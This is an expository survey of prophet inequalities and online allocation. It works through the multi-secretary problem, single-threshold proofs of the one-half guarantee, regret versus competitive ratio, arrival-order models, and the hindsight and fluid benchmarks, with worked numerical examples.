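# Prophet inequalities and the unavoidable loss of online allocation against the hindsight optimum

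## The allocation problem and its two ways of keeping score

Online allocation is the problem of handing out a limited supply to requests that arrive one at a time, when each request needs a final answer before the next one appears. An airline selling its last forty seats on a flight faces this problem, as does an employer who has one vacancy and may not be able to call back last week's candidates. In the standard version, the decision-maker knows how likely each possible value of a request is, but not which values will turn up. A prophet inequality is a theorem that compares her expected earnings with those of a prophet, a fictional rival who sees every value before choosing and so never does worse. Prophet inequalities bound her shortfall as a share of the prophet's earnings, while a second body of work, mostly in operations research, bounds it as an absolute amount.

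The problem was studied long before anyone compared the player with a prophet. In 1875 the English mathematician Arthur Cayley described a lottery in which a player draws a ticket and either keeps its value or draws again from the remaining tickets, up to a fixed number of draws. According to Ferguson's *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (1989), Cayley solved it by reasoning backwards from the last draw. With tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds, the right to one redraw raises the player's expectation from 10/4 to 38/12. Moser revived the problem in 1956, replacing the tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. Two decades later, Krengel and Sucheston announced the first results on the comparison with a prophet in *Semiamarts and finite values* (1977). They credited the exact constant, one half, to D. J. H. Garling, according to the textbook draft *Prophet Inequalities* by Correa, Dütting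 and colleagues (2025). Meanwhile, revenue management, the study of how to sell capacity that perishes on a fixed date, grew out of the airline and hotel industries. Its classical planning methods, which work with average demand, date back at least to papers from 1994 and 1998, according to Zhang's *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (2026). In 2007 Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Sandholm applied prophet inequalities to the design of prices and auctions, and computer scientists have driven much of the subject since.

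### The seller's problem

A seller has k identical seats, and n buyers arrive in a known order. Buyer i values a seat at V_i, a non-negative random variable with distribution F_i, and the values are independent. The seller knows n and all the distributions in advance, but learns each value only when that buyer arrives. She must then accept or reject the buyer. Accepting uses up a seat and adds the buyer's value to her total, while a rejected buyer is lost for good. She wants to maximize her expected total.

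When all the values come from one distribution, this is the multi-secretary problem. The name is a little loose, since Ferguson reserves "secretary problem" for problems in which the payoff depends only on the candidates' relative ranks, and here it depends on their actual values. The literature on regret uses the name anyway. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) gives selling airline seats to customers in different fare classes as a standard application.

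An online policy is any rule that accepts or rejects each arrival irrevocably, using only the known distributions and what the seller has seen so far. It may randomize, but it may never accept more than k buyers. The hindsight optimum, H(n, k), is the expected value of the best allocation chosen after all the values are visible, which here is the expected sum of the k largest values. It is also called the ex-post benchmark, the offline optimum or the prophet's value. The prophet picks the best buyers in each possible run of events, and H(n, k) is the average of the resulting totals over all runs. Since the prophet could always copy the seller's choices, no online policy has an expected value above H(n, k).

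### What a seat is worth

The best online policy follows from Cayley's trick of starting at the end. Let J(s, c) be the most the seller can expect to earn from the last s buyers with c seats in hand, so that J(0, c) = J(s, 0) = 0. Suppose s buyers remain, and the first of them turns out to have value v. If she rejects him, she can expect J(s−1, c) from the others. If she accepts, she has v and can expect a further J(s−1, c−1). So she should accept exactly when

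v ≥ J(s−1, c) − J(s−1, c−1).

The right-hand side is the marginal value of a unit of capacity: the amount by which one more seat would raise her expected earnings from the buyers still to come. Call it p. Averaging the better of her two options over the possible values V of the current buyer gives the dynamic program

J(s, c) = E[max{J(s−1, c), V + J(s−1, c−1)}] = J(s−1, c) + E[(V − p)⁺],

where (x)⁺ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Reading the second form from left to right, an extra buyer is worth the expected amount by which his value exceeds the price of the seat he would take. Zhang proves the rule for values with a common distribution, but the argument works buyer by buyer and covers different distributions too. The seller starts from the last buyer and fills in a table of roughly n times k numbers, which then settles every decision.

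The table needs only two coordinates. It can leave out what the seller has already earned because that adds the same constant to both options, as Arlotto and Gurvich show formally. It can also leave out the values of earlier buyers because values are independent, so earlier ones give no information about later ones. Without independence, the table can become much larger. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who does not know which of several "worlds" generates the values, and its dynamic program runs over exponentially many histories.

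Instead of inspecting v, the seller can post the threshold as a price p and let each buyer decide. The buyers who pay are exactly those she would have accepted. Correa and colleagues use the example of finding a home for a used bicycle. A buyer with value v who pays p keeps v − p, so the sum of accepted values is the joint gain of seller and buyers, and her revenue is smaller. The sum equals her revenue only when the value is itself the payment, as with a fixed fare.

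### Two buyers and one seat

Take the smallest case that is not trivial: n = 2, k = 1, both values uniform on [0, 1]. If the seat is still free when the second buyer arrives, the seller accepts whatever he brings, which is worth 1/2 on average. Hence J(1, 1) = 1/2, and she should accept the first buyer exactly when his value is at least 1/2. That happens half the time, and such a value averages 3/4. So

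J(2, 1) = 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8.

The prophet takes the larger of the two values. The larger value is below x only if both are, which has probability x², so its mean is 2/3. The seller therefore gets 5/8 ÷ 2/3 = 15/16 of the hindsight optimum and falls short of it by 2/3 − 5/8 = 1/24.

The best policy's expected loss of 1/24 comes from two kinds of mistake. She may accept a first value above 1/2 and then see a higher second value, or reject a first value below 1/2 and then see an even lower one. Each mistake has probability 1/8 and loses 1/6 on average when it happens, so each contributes 1/48. Raising the threshold makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, and lowering it does the reverse; the total loss is smallest at 1/2. No policy can avoid this loss entirely, because the information needed to prevent it does not exist yet when she decides.

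With one seat and more buyers, the same calculation repeats for each added buyer. Let E_s be the highest expected value an online rule can achieve with s buyers left, each with a value drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Then E_{s+1} = (1 + E_s²)/2, a recursion that *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) attributes to Moser. Its values begin 1/2, 5/8, 89/128 and approach 1.

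Adding a second seat lowers the minimum value needed to accept the first buyer. With three buyers to come, each with a uniform value, that minimum is J(2, 1) = 5/8 if there is one seat and J(2, 2) − J(2, 1) = 1 − 5/8 = 3/8 if there are two.

### Share lost and amount lost

An instance is a choice of n, k and the distributions. The first score is the competitive ratio, which is a policy's expected value divided by the hindsight optimum, in the worst case over a class of instances. The second is regret, which is the hindsight optimum minus the policy's expected value. The 15/16 above is the ratio on one instance. Over all instances with a single seat and independent distributions, the best competitive ratio is one half.

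On a single instance, the policy with the higher expected value does better on both scores, because both compare that value with the same H(n, k). The two scores can give different rankings when the comparison is across instances.

Three buyers with values uniform on [0, 1] show how the regret can stay the same while the ratio changes. With one seat, the best online value is 89/128 and the hindsight optimum is 3/4. With two seats, they are 153/128 and 5/4. The regret is 7/128 in both cases because choosing two of three buyers is equivalent to choosing one to turn away, and the uniform distribution is symmetric. But the ratio of the online value to the optimum rises from about 0.927 with one seat to 0.956 with two, because the optimum is larger and the loss is the same.

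The two measures also have different worst instances. Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (2001), in *A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities*, use a sure value of μ followed by a gamble that pays 1 with probability μ and otherwise nothing. The seller can expect μ whatever she does, and the prophet can expect μ(2 − μ). For μ = 0.01, she gets just over half of the prophet's value, yet her regret is under 0.01. At μ = 1/2, her share rises to two thirds, but her regret is 1/4. This is the largest possible regret for one choice among independent values in [0, 1]. Hill and Kertz (1981), in *Additive comparisons of stop rule and supremum expectations*, proved that for such values in an interval [a, b], the gap between the prophet and the best online policy is at most (b − a)/4.

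The choice of score matters most in practice as n grows. In an invented example, the hindsight optimum of an instance of size n is n, policy A loses 0.4 at every size, and policy B loses 0.2√n.

| n | Regret of A | Regret of B | Ratio of A | Ratio of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.996 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.99996 | 0.998 |

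The worst row, n = 1, determines the competitive ratio, which is 0.8 for B and 0.6 for A. On large instances, however, A has lower regret than B, by a margin that grows without limit. The ratios for large n don't reveal this difference because both tend to 1.

Arlotto and Gurvich study the multi-secretary problem with finitely many possible values and compare adaptive policies, which respond to the number of seats left, with non-adaptive ones, which fix their acceptance probabilities in advance. The best adaptive policy has regret below a constant that does not depend on n or k. For capacities in a broad middle range, every non-adaptive policy has regret of at least order √n. The hindsight optimum grows in proportion to n in that range, so the best policies of both kinds earn a share of it that approaches 1, and only the regret shows how much adapting is worth. Consistent with this, *Algorithms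 for Online Matching, Assortment, and Pricing with Tight Weight-dependent Competitive Ratios* (2019) observes that work on regret tends to study growing numbers of customers, while competitive analysis does not.

The ratio also depends on where zero is set. Gnedin (2026), in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, treats Moser's problem as one of minimising, like that of a shopper who sees n random prices between 0 and 1 and must take one. With n = 100, the best policy pays a little under 0.019 on average, while a prophet would pay 1/101, or 0.0099. The shopper pays about 1.9 times the prophet's price, and this factor tends to 2 as n grows. If the value of the purchase is instead defined as 1 minus the price, the same decisions earn about 99.1% of the prophet's value, and that share tends to 1. The regret is about 0.009 in both cases. However, regret is measured in money and changes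 with the currency, while a ratio does not, so a regret figure means little without the scale of the values.

### Two opposite meanings of "lower bound"

"Lower bound" and "upper bound" mean different things depending on the score. When the score is a ratio, a lower bound is usually a level of performance that some policy achieves. In the lecture notes of Ma (2025), in *4.5 Proofs of the basic Prophet Inequality*, it is a minimum for the policy's expected value, and AmaniHamedani and colleagues accordingly use "upper bound" for a proof that no policy can exceed a certain ratio. When the score is regret, a lower bound is a loss that every online policy must incur, as in Zhang's results, and an upper bound is a loss that some policy does not exceed. The neutral terms are "guarantee" for a statement that some policy does at least this well, and "lower bound on regret" for a statement that every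 policy loses at least this much.

One way to prove the pessimistic kind is to draw the instance at random from a distribution that the policy knows, and show that its average loss is still large. This gives a Bayesian lower bound. For example, suppose a seller has one seat and two buyers. The first buyer's value is 1, and the second's is 0 in one world and 2 in the other. A fair coin toss chooses the world, and the seller knows the odds but not the outcome. Accepting the first buyer earns 1, and waiting earns 1 on average, so every policy averages 1. The prophet averages 1.5, so the average regret is 1/2. Since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, every policy has regret of at least 1/2 in at least one of the two worlds. This bound does not depend on how the world is chosen, so it also holds for a seller who was never told the odds.

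The bound is also tight here, because a seller who accepts the first buyer with probability 1/2 has regret of exactly 1/2 in both worlds. AmaniHamedani and colleagues point to a general version of this result for ratios, in which the best competitive ratio against an adversary equals the best ratio on the hardest Bayesian problem. The 1/24 for two uniform buyers is also a Bayesian lower bound, where the random instance is the pair of values. That seller could not reduce her expected loss below 1/24 even though she knew the distribution exactly.

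## Choosing one item: what half of the maximum means

Suppose the seller has one seat, and the buyers' values V_i are independent but may come from different distributions. The hindsight optimum H is then the expected value of the largest V_i. Krengel, Sucheston and Garling proved that, for any number of buyers and any distributions, some online policy earns at least H/2 in expectation, and that no larger fraction works for every instance. Correa and colleagues recount that before Garling's contribution, Krengel and Sucheston had shown only that the best fraction lies between a quarter and a half.

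The theorem compares averages, so in a single run the seller may still earn nothing while the prophet earns a large amount.

### One price is enough

In the simplest proof, the seller posts one price τ and sells to the first buyer whose value is at least τ. Let q be the probability that at least one buyer meets the price. The value she collects is the price (revenue) plus the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds it (surplus).

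Expected revenue is qτ, since she sells with probability q.

Buyer i adds (V_i − τ)⁺ to the surplus if the seat is still free when he arrives. Whether it is free depends only on earlier buyers' values, which are independent of V_i, so his expected contribution is E[(V_i − τ)⁺] times the probability that the seat is free. That probability is at least 1 − q, the chance that the seat never sells. Expected surplus is therefore at least (1 − q)S, where S is the sum of E[(V_i − τ)⁺] over all buyers. The proof uses independence only in this step. If values were correlated, the high values might occur just when the seat has already been sold.

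It remains to compare S with H. The largest value in any run is at most τ plus its own excess over τ, and so at most τ plus everybody's excess. Taking averages gives H ≤ τ + S, and therefore

seller's expected value ≥ qτ + (1 − q)(H − τ).

Setting τ = H/2 makes both brackets equal to H/2, so q drops out and the seller gets her half. If the seat usually sells, she usually collects the price, and if it often stays unsold, nearly every buyer with a high value had the chance to buy it.

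For the two buyers with uniform values, H is 2/3 and the price is 1/3. The seat sells with probability 8/9, which yields an expected value of 16/27, or about 0.593. That is 8/9 of the prophet's 2/3, well above the guaranteed half. The best online policy achieves 5/8 because it drops the price to zero for the last buyer instead of keeping a single price.

The bound also shows which other prices work. Its right-hand side equals

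H/2 + (2q − 1)(τ − H/2),

which is at least H/2 whenever the two brackets have the same sign or one of them is zero. A price with q = 1/2 will therefore do, and so will any price between that one and H/2. The price with q = 1/2 is a median of the largest value, and Samuel-Cahn (1984), in *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved the guarantee for it, in a version where the seller takes the last buyer if nobody has met the price. Discrete values cause a difficulty, because q may jump past 1/2. If every value is a sure 1, for instance, q is 1 at any price up to 1 and 0 above it. Samuel-Cahn therefore considered two rules, one that accepts a value equal to the median and one that rejects it, and showed that at least one of them earns half. Ma explains why. Tossing a coin at ties would bring q to exactly 1/2, and at a fixed price the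 bound qτ + (1 − q)S is a straight line in q, so moving q to one of its two ends cannot lower it.

Randomizing can still improve a single-threshold policy. Correa and colleagues give an example with two buyers, each equally likely to have value 1 or 2. Without randomizing, no single threshold earns more than 1.5 on average. Accepting a 1 with probability 1/2 raises this to 25/16, or about 1.56. The best online policy accepts the first value only if it is 2 and otherwise takes the second, which earns 1.75, the same as the prophet.

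The price doesn't have to be exact. *Identity-Truthful Online Decision-Making* (2026) describes each price by its quantile, the probability that the largest value falls below it, and proves that the quantiles of prices earning at least half the expected maximum form an interval of length at least 1/2. With two uniform buyers, every price from 0 to about 0.79 (quantiles from 0 to about 0.63) earns at least half. The seller doesn't even need to know the distributions if she has one past observation from each. *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (2019) shows that using the largest observation as the price also guarantees half.

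The best online policy earns at least as much as any single price, so it inherits the guarantee. Ma also derives this directly from the dynamic program. Let J_i be the best online value from buyer i onwards, with J_{n+1} = 0. Each buyer adds the expected excess of his value over the price of the seat, so J_i − J_{i+1} = E[(V_i − J_{i+1})⁺], and adding these up gives

J_1 = Σ E[(V_i − J_{i+1})⁺] ≥ Σ E[(V_i − J_1)⁺] ≥ H − J_1.

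The first inequality replaces each later threshold by the larger number J_1. The second is the earlier bound on the largest value, with J_1 as the price. Hence J_1 ≥ H/2. Hill and Kertz show in *Ratio Comparisons of Supremum and Stop Rule Expectations* that the best policy earns strictly more than H/2 when the expected values are finite and positive.

### The instance that forces one half

The seller's share of the prophet's expected value can be arbitrarily close to half, even when it is strictly more than half. In a rescaled version of the previous section's sure-thing-and-gamble instance, the first buyer has a sure value of 1, and the second has value 1/ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the seller expects 1 whether she accepts the first buyer or waits for the second, while the prophet expects 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. The seller's share is 50.3%, and it falls towards 50% as ε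 shrinks.

The seller's loss depends largely on the order of arrival. If the long shot came first, she would accept it when it paid and take the sure 1 otherwise, earning 1.99 on average, as the prophet does. The rarity of the prize also matters, because the prophet collects the sure 1 whenever the long shot fails.

The instance also depends on the seller being exactly indifferent between accepting and waiting, which is when knowing the future helps most. If the sure value is 2 instead of 1, she accepts it and earns 2 against the prophet's 2.98, a share of 67%. If it is 0.5, she waits, and her share is again 67%.

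Prices with the same guarantee can give quite different results on this instance. At a price of H/2 = 0.995, the seller always accepts the first buyer and never wins the prize of 100. Under the median rule, with a coin for ties, she accepts him about half the time and so wins the prize about half as often as the prophet. Correa and colleagues prove more generally that, with q = 1/2, her chance of earning more than x is at least half of the prophet's chance for every x.

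### The additive version: a quarter of the range

Hill and Kertz showed that for values between 0 and 1, the regret, which is the prophet's expected value minus the seller's, is at most 1/4. The regret reaches this limit when the first value is certain to be 1/2 and the second is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The seller then expects 1/2 and the prophet 3/4.

A short induction proves the bound and yields the factor of two along the way. Suppose a prophet already holds a fallback worth c, with c ≥ J_i, and may exchange it for the best of the values from buyer i onwards. The claim is that he can expect at most

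c + (1 − c)J_i.

Once all the buyers have gone, J is 0, and the claim just says that he keeps c. Now assume the claim for the buyers after i. Buyer i raises the fallback to m = max(c, V_i), and by assumption the prophet then expects at most the average of m + (1 − m)J_{i+1}. Writing out both expressions and cancelling the common terms leaves one thing to check:

(1 − J_{i+1}) E[(V_i − c)⁺] ≤ (1 − c) E[(V_i − J_{i+1})⁺].

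This holds value by value, because c ≥ J_{i+1} and no value exceeds 1. Starting with c = J_1 gives

H ≤ J_1 + (1 − J_1)J_1 = J_1(2 − J_1).

So the gap H − J_1 is at most J_1(1 − J_1), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at J_1 = 1/2. The ratio H/J_1 is at most 2 − J_1, so it gets close to 2 only when the seller's expected value is tiny compared with the highest possible value. Both bounds hold with equality when a guaranteed value of μ is followed by a gamble that is worth 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, for every μ between 0 and 1. This family therefore includes the worst cases for both the gap and the ratio.

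Hill and Kertz describe their result in terms of a side payment. The game is at least fair to the seller if the prophet pays her 1/8 before play begins. In the worst case, both end up with 5/8.

With identical distributions the loss is smaller. *Exact Finite-Horizon Difference Prophet Inequalities for Randomized Single-Threshold Rules* (Kleiner, 2026) gives the exact worst gap when the seller uses a single threshold and takes the last buyer if nobody has met it. For two buyers the worst gap is 1/16, which occurs when each buyer's value is 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The seller then earns 10/16 and the prophet 11/16. As the number of buyers grows, the worst gap rises towards 0.1736, which is well below 1/4 even though the seller may not change her threshold.

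Kleiner's solution chooses the probability x of rejecting any one buyer. A seller who rejects too readily may have to take a poor last value, while one who accepts too readily gives up better values later. As x rises, the worst loss from rejecting too readily grows and the worst loss from accepting too readily shrinks. The optimal x makes these two losses equal. It depends only on the number of buyers, though the seller needs the distribution to turn it into a price.

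### What the arrival order is worth

The one-half instance works because an adversary makes the sure value arrive first. If the same two buyers arrive in random order, the seller earns 1.99 half the time and 1 the other half. Her average of 1.495 is 75% of the prophet's. Other instances give a lower ratio under random order, and nobody yet knows the exact constant for that model. The known results for the four standard models, as of late 2026, are as follows.

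| Arrival model | Share of H that some policy guarantees | No policy can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Uniformly random order | 0.7005 | 0.7235 |
| Seller picks the order | 0.74500001 | 0.7454 |
| Identical distributions | 0.7454 | 0.7454 |

The best known guarantee for the random-order model, usually called "prophet secretary", was 0.688 until October 2026. Li (2026) raised it to 0.7005 in November, in *Breaking 0.70 in Prophet Secretary Using Only the Mean*. The ceiling of 0.7235 applies to a seller who learns the order only as it unfolds. The best known ceiling for a seller who knows the order in advance is 0.7254.

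With identical distributions the order makes no difference, and the exact constant has a formula. It is the number Γ that solves

Γ ∫₀¹ dx / (1 − Γφ(x)) = 1, where φ(x) = x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x),

which gives Γ ≈ 0.74544. Hill and Kertz's work in 1982 and Kertz's in 1986 established it as a ceiling, and a later algorithm reached it. Since a seller with identically distributed buyers gains nothing from choosing their order, 0.7454 is also a ceiling for the model in which she picks the order.

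*Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (Peng and Tang, 2026) proves a guarantee of 0.74500001 for that model, up from 0.7258 in previous work and within 0.00045 of the ceiling. This is also well above 0.7235, so choosing the order guarantees strictly more than shuffling it. Hill showed in 1983 that choosing the order can at most double the best online value, and that an order fixed in advance does as well as one that responds to the values seen.

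Their method is easiest to understand from a proof for fixed order that Ma presents. In it, the seller aims to accept each buyer with a fixed fraction c of the probability with which the prophet would pick him. When the last buyer arrives, the probability that she has already sold the seat may be close to c. The seat is then free with probability about 1 − c, and she needs this probability to be at least c, so c can be at most 1/2.

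A seller who chooses the order can spread this burden more evenly. In Peng and Tang's scheme, she draws a random arrival time for each buyer from a distribution specific to him, then approaches the buyers in order of those times. Each buyer faces his own threshold, which falls over time. When buyer i has value v, she aims to accept him with probability exactly Γ times the probability that v is the largest value. If she does this for every buyer, her chance of earning more than any level x is Γ times the prophet's chance, and her expected value is ΓH. In the instance with the sure 1 and the long shot, with Γ = 0.745, she would accept the 100 in 74.5% of the cases where it appears, and the sure 1 with probability 0.745 × 0.99.

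The required arrival times may not exist. Once the thresholds are set, the target determines how much probability buyer i must have of arriving at each moment. He needs more at late moments, because the seat may be gone by then. Peng and Tang call the total his load. If it exceeds 1, no probability distribution can supply it. So the problem is to schedule the buyers so that every load is at most 1 on every possible instance.

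Peng and Tang use one scheduling rule for all buyers. They rank each possible largest value by how exceptional it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each rank, the rule specifies how much of the corresponding chance of having the largest value the seller should have matched by each time. Two obvious rules, matching rank u at time u and matching all ranks at an even pace, both fail for guarantees above 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. A better rule comes from buyers who very rarely have the largest value. When there are many identically distributed buyers, all of them are like this, and the optimal threshold path is known. Exactly one scheduling rule puts every such buyer on that path, whatever the pattern of his chances, and Peng and Tang prove by hand that it works up to 0.7389. It fails close to the ceiling because buyers who frequently have the largest value behave differently. Their final rule is a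 small perturbation of this one, specified by 69 integers.

This part of the proof uses a computer. A buyer's chances of winning can vary over the ranks in infinitely many ways, but the perturbation affects the buyer's schedule only through four numbers, each a total over a block of ranks. Estimates proved by hand bound the load of every buyer whose four numbers lie in a given region. The program covers the four-dimensional space with finitely many such regions and checks that the bounds hold in each. It uses interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each calculation, so that rounding errors cannot make a failed check appear to pass. It also allows for errors in numerical integration, interpolation and the tails. The step from "every load is at most 1" to "the seller earns ΓH" is proved by hand.

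### Knowing only the expected maximum

Setting the price at H/2 requires knowing only H about the distributions, so in fixed order a seller who knows only H has the same worst-case guarantee as one who knows the distributions in full. In the more favourable models, one would expect a seller who knows only H to have a lower guarantee than one with full knowledge. Until recently, the best guarantee from H alone was 1 − 1/e, both for identical distributions and for random order.

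*Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) raised these figures to 0.7419 and 0.6902. The seller draws n random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them, and assigns them to the buyers in order as arrival times. She accepts the first buyer whose value exceeds H·θ(t), where t is the buyer's arrival time and θ is a curve, fixed in advance, that falls to zero at t = 1. Even the straight line θ(t) = 1 − t guarantees 0.6906 for identical distributions. The better curves fall slowly at first, when many buyers are still to come, and faster towards the end.

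For identical distributions, then, knowing only the number H is enough to guarantee about 99.5% of what knowing the full distribution would. Curves fixed in advance can do almost no better, since none can guarantee more than 0.74197. Feng and colleagues also show that the best guarantee for any policy given only H, adaptive or not, is at most a constant strictly below 0.7454.

In random order, curves fixed in advance cannot guarantee more than 0.694451, and Li shows that choosing among them at random does not help. Li's rule exceeds this limit by taking into account the values the seller has already seen. Until time 0.84, she accepts a value only if it is above the curve and the highest so far. After that, she accepts any value above the curve. The curve falls from 0.74H at the start to 0.32H at time 0.84 and zero at the end.

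The gain is clearest when many buyers share the same moderate value. Suppose they all have value 0.345H, the level that Li's curve reaches at time 0.6. Without the record condition, the seller would accept one of them almost immediately after time 0.6 and miss any rare high value that came later. Li's rule ranks equal values at random. If the top-ranked of these buyers to arrive by time 0.8 came before time 0.6, the seller accepts none of those who arrive between the two times. This happens with probability 0.6/0.8, so the seat is still free at time 0.8 three times out of four. Dropping the condition at time 0.84 guards against the opposite risk, that one high early value would prevent the seller from accepting anybody later.

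Li's guarantee of 0.7005 also holds for a seller who knows every distribution, since she can ignore that information, and it is the best guarantee known for her. The gap between 0.7005 and 0.7235 therefore exists at least partly because no one has yet found a way to use the extra information to improve the guarantee.

### Thinning the input

Another way to test how robust the factor of two is would be to keep the buyers' order but remove some of them at random. In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (Banerjee, Jiang and Munagala, 2026), each buyer stays with probability r, and both the seller and the prophet face only those who remain. The seller knows r but learns who remains only as they arrive.

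Thinning weakens the original example. At r = 1/2, the instance with the sure 1 and the prize of 100 gives the seller 0.75 and the prophet 0.9975, so her share rises from 50% to 75%. But an adversary who knows r can restore the example by including enough buyers with a sure value of 1 that at least one almost certainly remains, and by doubling the prize to 200. After thinning, the prize is worth 1 on average, so the seller is again indifferent and her share falls to 50.1%. A similar construction works at any single rate, so the factor of two remains.

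The repaired instance has a weakness of its own. With nobody removed, the prize is worth 2 on average, so the seller waits for it and earns 2 against the prophet's 2.99, a share of 67%. Banerjee and colleagues prove that every instance has some such weakness. For two rates q < p with ρ = q/p, the prophet's value is at most

2 − ρ(1 − ρ) / (2(3 − ρ))

times the best online value at one of the two rates or the other. The improvement is small. At ρ = 1/2 the factor is 1.95, which means a share of just over 51%, and no choice of ρ brings this bound much lower.

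The proof starts from the dynamic-programming argument for one half and keeps track of two losses that the argument drops. The first comes from replacing each later threshold with J_1. The second comes from bounding the largest value by J_1 plus every buyer's excess, although the prophet can collect only one excess. The factor of two is nearly exact only if both losses are nearly zero. An adversary can make both nearly zero at one rate by tuning the prize to the number of buyers who remain, but at a second rate, at least one of the losses is substantial for the same instance.

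## Which benchmark: hindsight, averages or the best online policy

In the instance with the sure 1 and the long shot, even the best online policy earns only about 50% of the hindsight optimum, so a low score there doesn't mean the seller chose badly. Researchers also compare policies with the best online value, which is never above the hindsight optimum, and with the fluid benchmark, which is never below it. The choice of benchmark can change the measured loss of the same policy from zero to order √n.

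### Three values in a fixed order

Suppose there are n buyers and k identical seats, and each buyer's value is a_j with probability f_j, where a₁ > a₂ > … > a_m. Let Z_j be the number of buyers with value a_j. Anyone who knew these counts would fill the seats from the highest value down, giving a total value v(Z, k). This total is the maximum of Σ a_j s_j, where s_j, the number of seats given to buyers with value a_j, is at most Z_j and the s_j add up to at most k.

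The hindsight optimum averages this total over all the possible counts, H(n, k) = E[v(Z, k)]. The fluid benchmark averages the counts first and then solves the problem once, D(n, k) = v(E[Z], k), where E[Z_j] = n·f_j. With J(n, k) for the best online value, the order is always

J(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) ≤ D(n, k).

The left inequality holds because the prophet could copy the seller. The right one follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average. To see that v is concave in the counts, take two sets of counts and a best plan for each. The average of the two plans uses at most k seats, stays within the average counts, and earns the average of the two totals. The best plan for the average counts earns at least that much. Arlotto and Gurvich, who call D the deterministic relaxation, reach the same conclusion directly by noting that the average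 numbers of buyers the prophet accepts at each value form a permitted plan for the fluid problem.

The same definitions work for continuous values, with acceptance probabilities in place of counts. For two buyers with values uniform on [0, 1] and one seat, the fluid plan accepts any value above 1/2. That fills one seat on average, at an average value of 3/4, so D = 3/4, compared with H = 2/3 and J = 5/8. No seller could carry out this plan, because both values are above 1/2 a quarter of the time and there is only one seat.

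A policy's shortfall against the fluid benchmark therefore has three parts: D − H, H − J, and J minus what the policy earns. With these two buyers, the single price of 1/3 from the previous section earns 16/27, which is 0.157 below the fluid benchmark. Of this, 0.083 comes from replacing random counts by averages and 0.042 from not knowing the future. A better policy could recover only the remaining 0.032.

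### A flawless policy that appears to lose 20

Now suppose there are 5,000 seats and 10,000 buyers, whose values are 1 or 0 with equal chance. On average 5,000 buyers have value 1, so the fluid benchmark is 5,000. The actual number, Z, has a standard deviation of 50. The prophet earns min(Z, 5,000), which is below 5,000 whenever Z is but never above it, so his average is about 4,980.

A seller who accepts every offer of 1 while seats remain also earns min(Z, 5,000) in every run, so her regret against hindsight is zero. She loses about 20 against the fluid benchmark, even though she could not have made better decisions.

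If the chance of a 1 is p and the capacity is np, the gap is the average shortfall of Z below its mean. That is half the mean absolute deviation, and the normal approximation gives

D − H ≈ √(np(1 − p) / 2π).

At p = 1/2 this is about 0.2√n, or 200 for a million buyers. The gap shrinks quickly as the capacity moves away from the expected number of 1s:

| Seats (10,000 buyers) | Fluid benchmark | Hindsight optimum | Gap |
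|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,899.6 | 0.4 |
| 4,950 | 4,950 | 4,945.8 | 4.2 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,980.1 | 19.9 |
| 5,050 | 5,000 | 4,995.8 | 4.2 |
| 5,100 | 5,000 | 4,999.6 | 0.4 |

Accepting every 1 matches the prophet in all five rows. As a function of Z, the prophet's total rises in a straight line up to the number of seats and is flat after that. The gap varies because Jensen's inequality is strict only where this function bends. With 5,100 seats, Z is almost always below the bend, while with 5,000 it falls on either side about equally often.

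A capacity at such a bend is called degenerate. One more seat is worth 1 to the fluid plan below 5,000 seats, where it still turns away some of the 1s, and 0 above 5,000, where only 0s are left to accept. With more possible values, the bends lie where k/n equals f₁, f₁ + f₂ and so on. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that D − H is never more than order √n, and that it is at most a₁m/(4ε) if k/n is at least ε away from every bend and from 0 and 1. The second bound does not grow with n because a distance of ε in k/n is εn seats, while the counts fluctuate only by order √n. For any d > 0, the excess of x over d is at most x²/(4d), so the average excess of a count over a level d above its mean is at most its variance divided by 4d. With a variance of at most n/4 and d = εn, that is at most 1/(16ε).

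Zhang (2026) argues in *Online Resource Allocation with Continuous Random Consumption* that capacities near a bend are often the norm in practice. Planners commonly provide enough capacity for expected demand plus a safety stock, which is usually proportional to the square root of demand. This puts capacity within a few standard deviations of the bend, where the gap can still grow like √n.

The fluid benchmark can be very accurate where there are no bends. For values uniform on [0, 1], it exceeds the expected hindsight optimum by k(n − k)/(2n(n + 1)), which is below 1/8 for every n and k.

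### What each yardstick is good for

A firm can compute the hindsight optimum, which is what perfect foresight would have earned, from a record of past requests without estimating any probabilities. *Resource-Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent for Online Linear Programming without Re-solving* (Lyu, 2026) writes it as a linear program whose inputs are the rewards and resource needs that occurred. Such programs usually allow fractional acceptance, but this changes little. Zhang shows that with d resources, the fractional optimum exceeds the best whole-number allocation by at most d times the largest reward. The hindsight optimum is also an upper bound on the performance of every policy, including one with better forecasts. The drawback is that the measured regret includes H − J, which nobody can recover.

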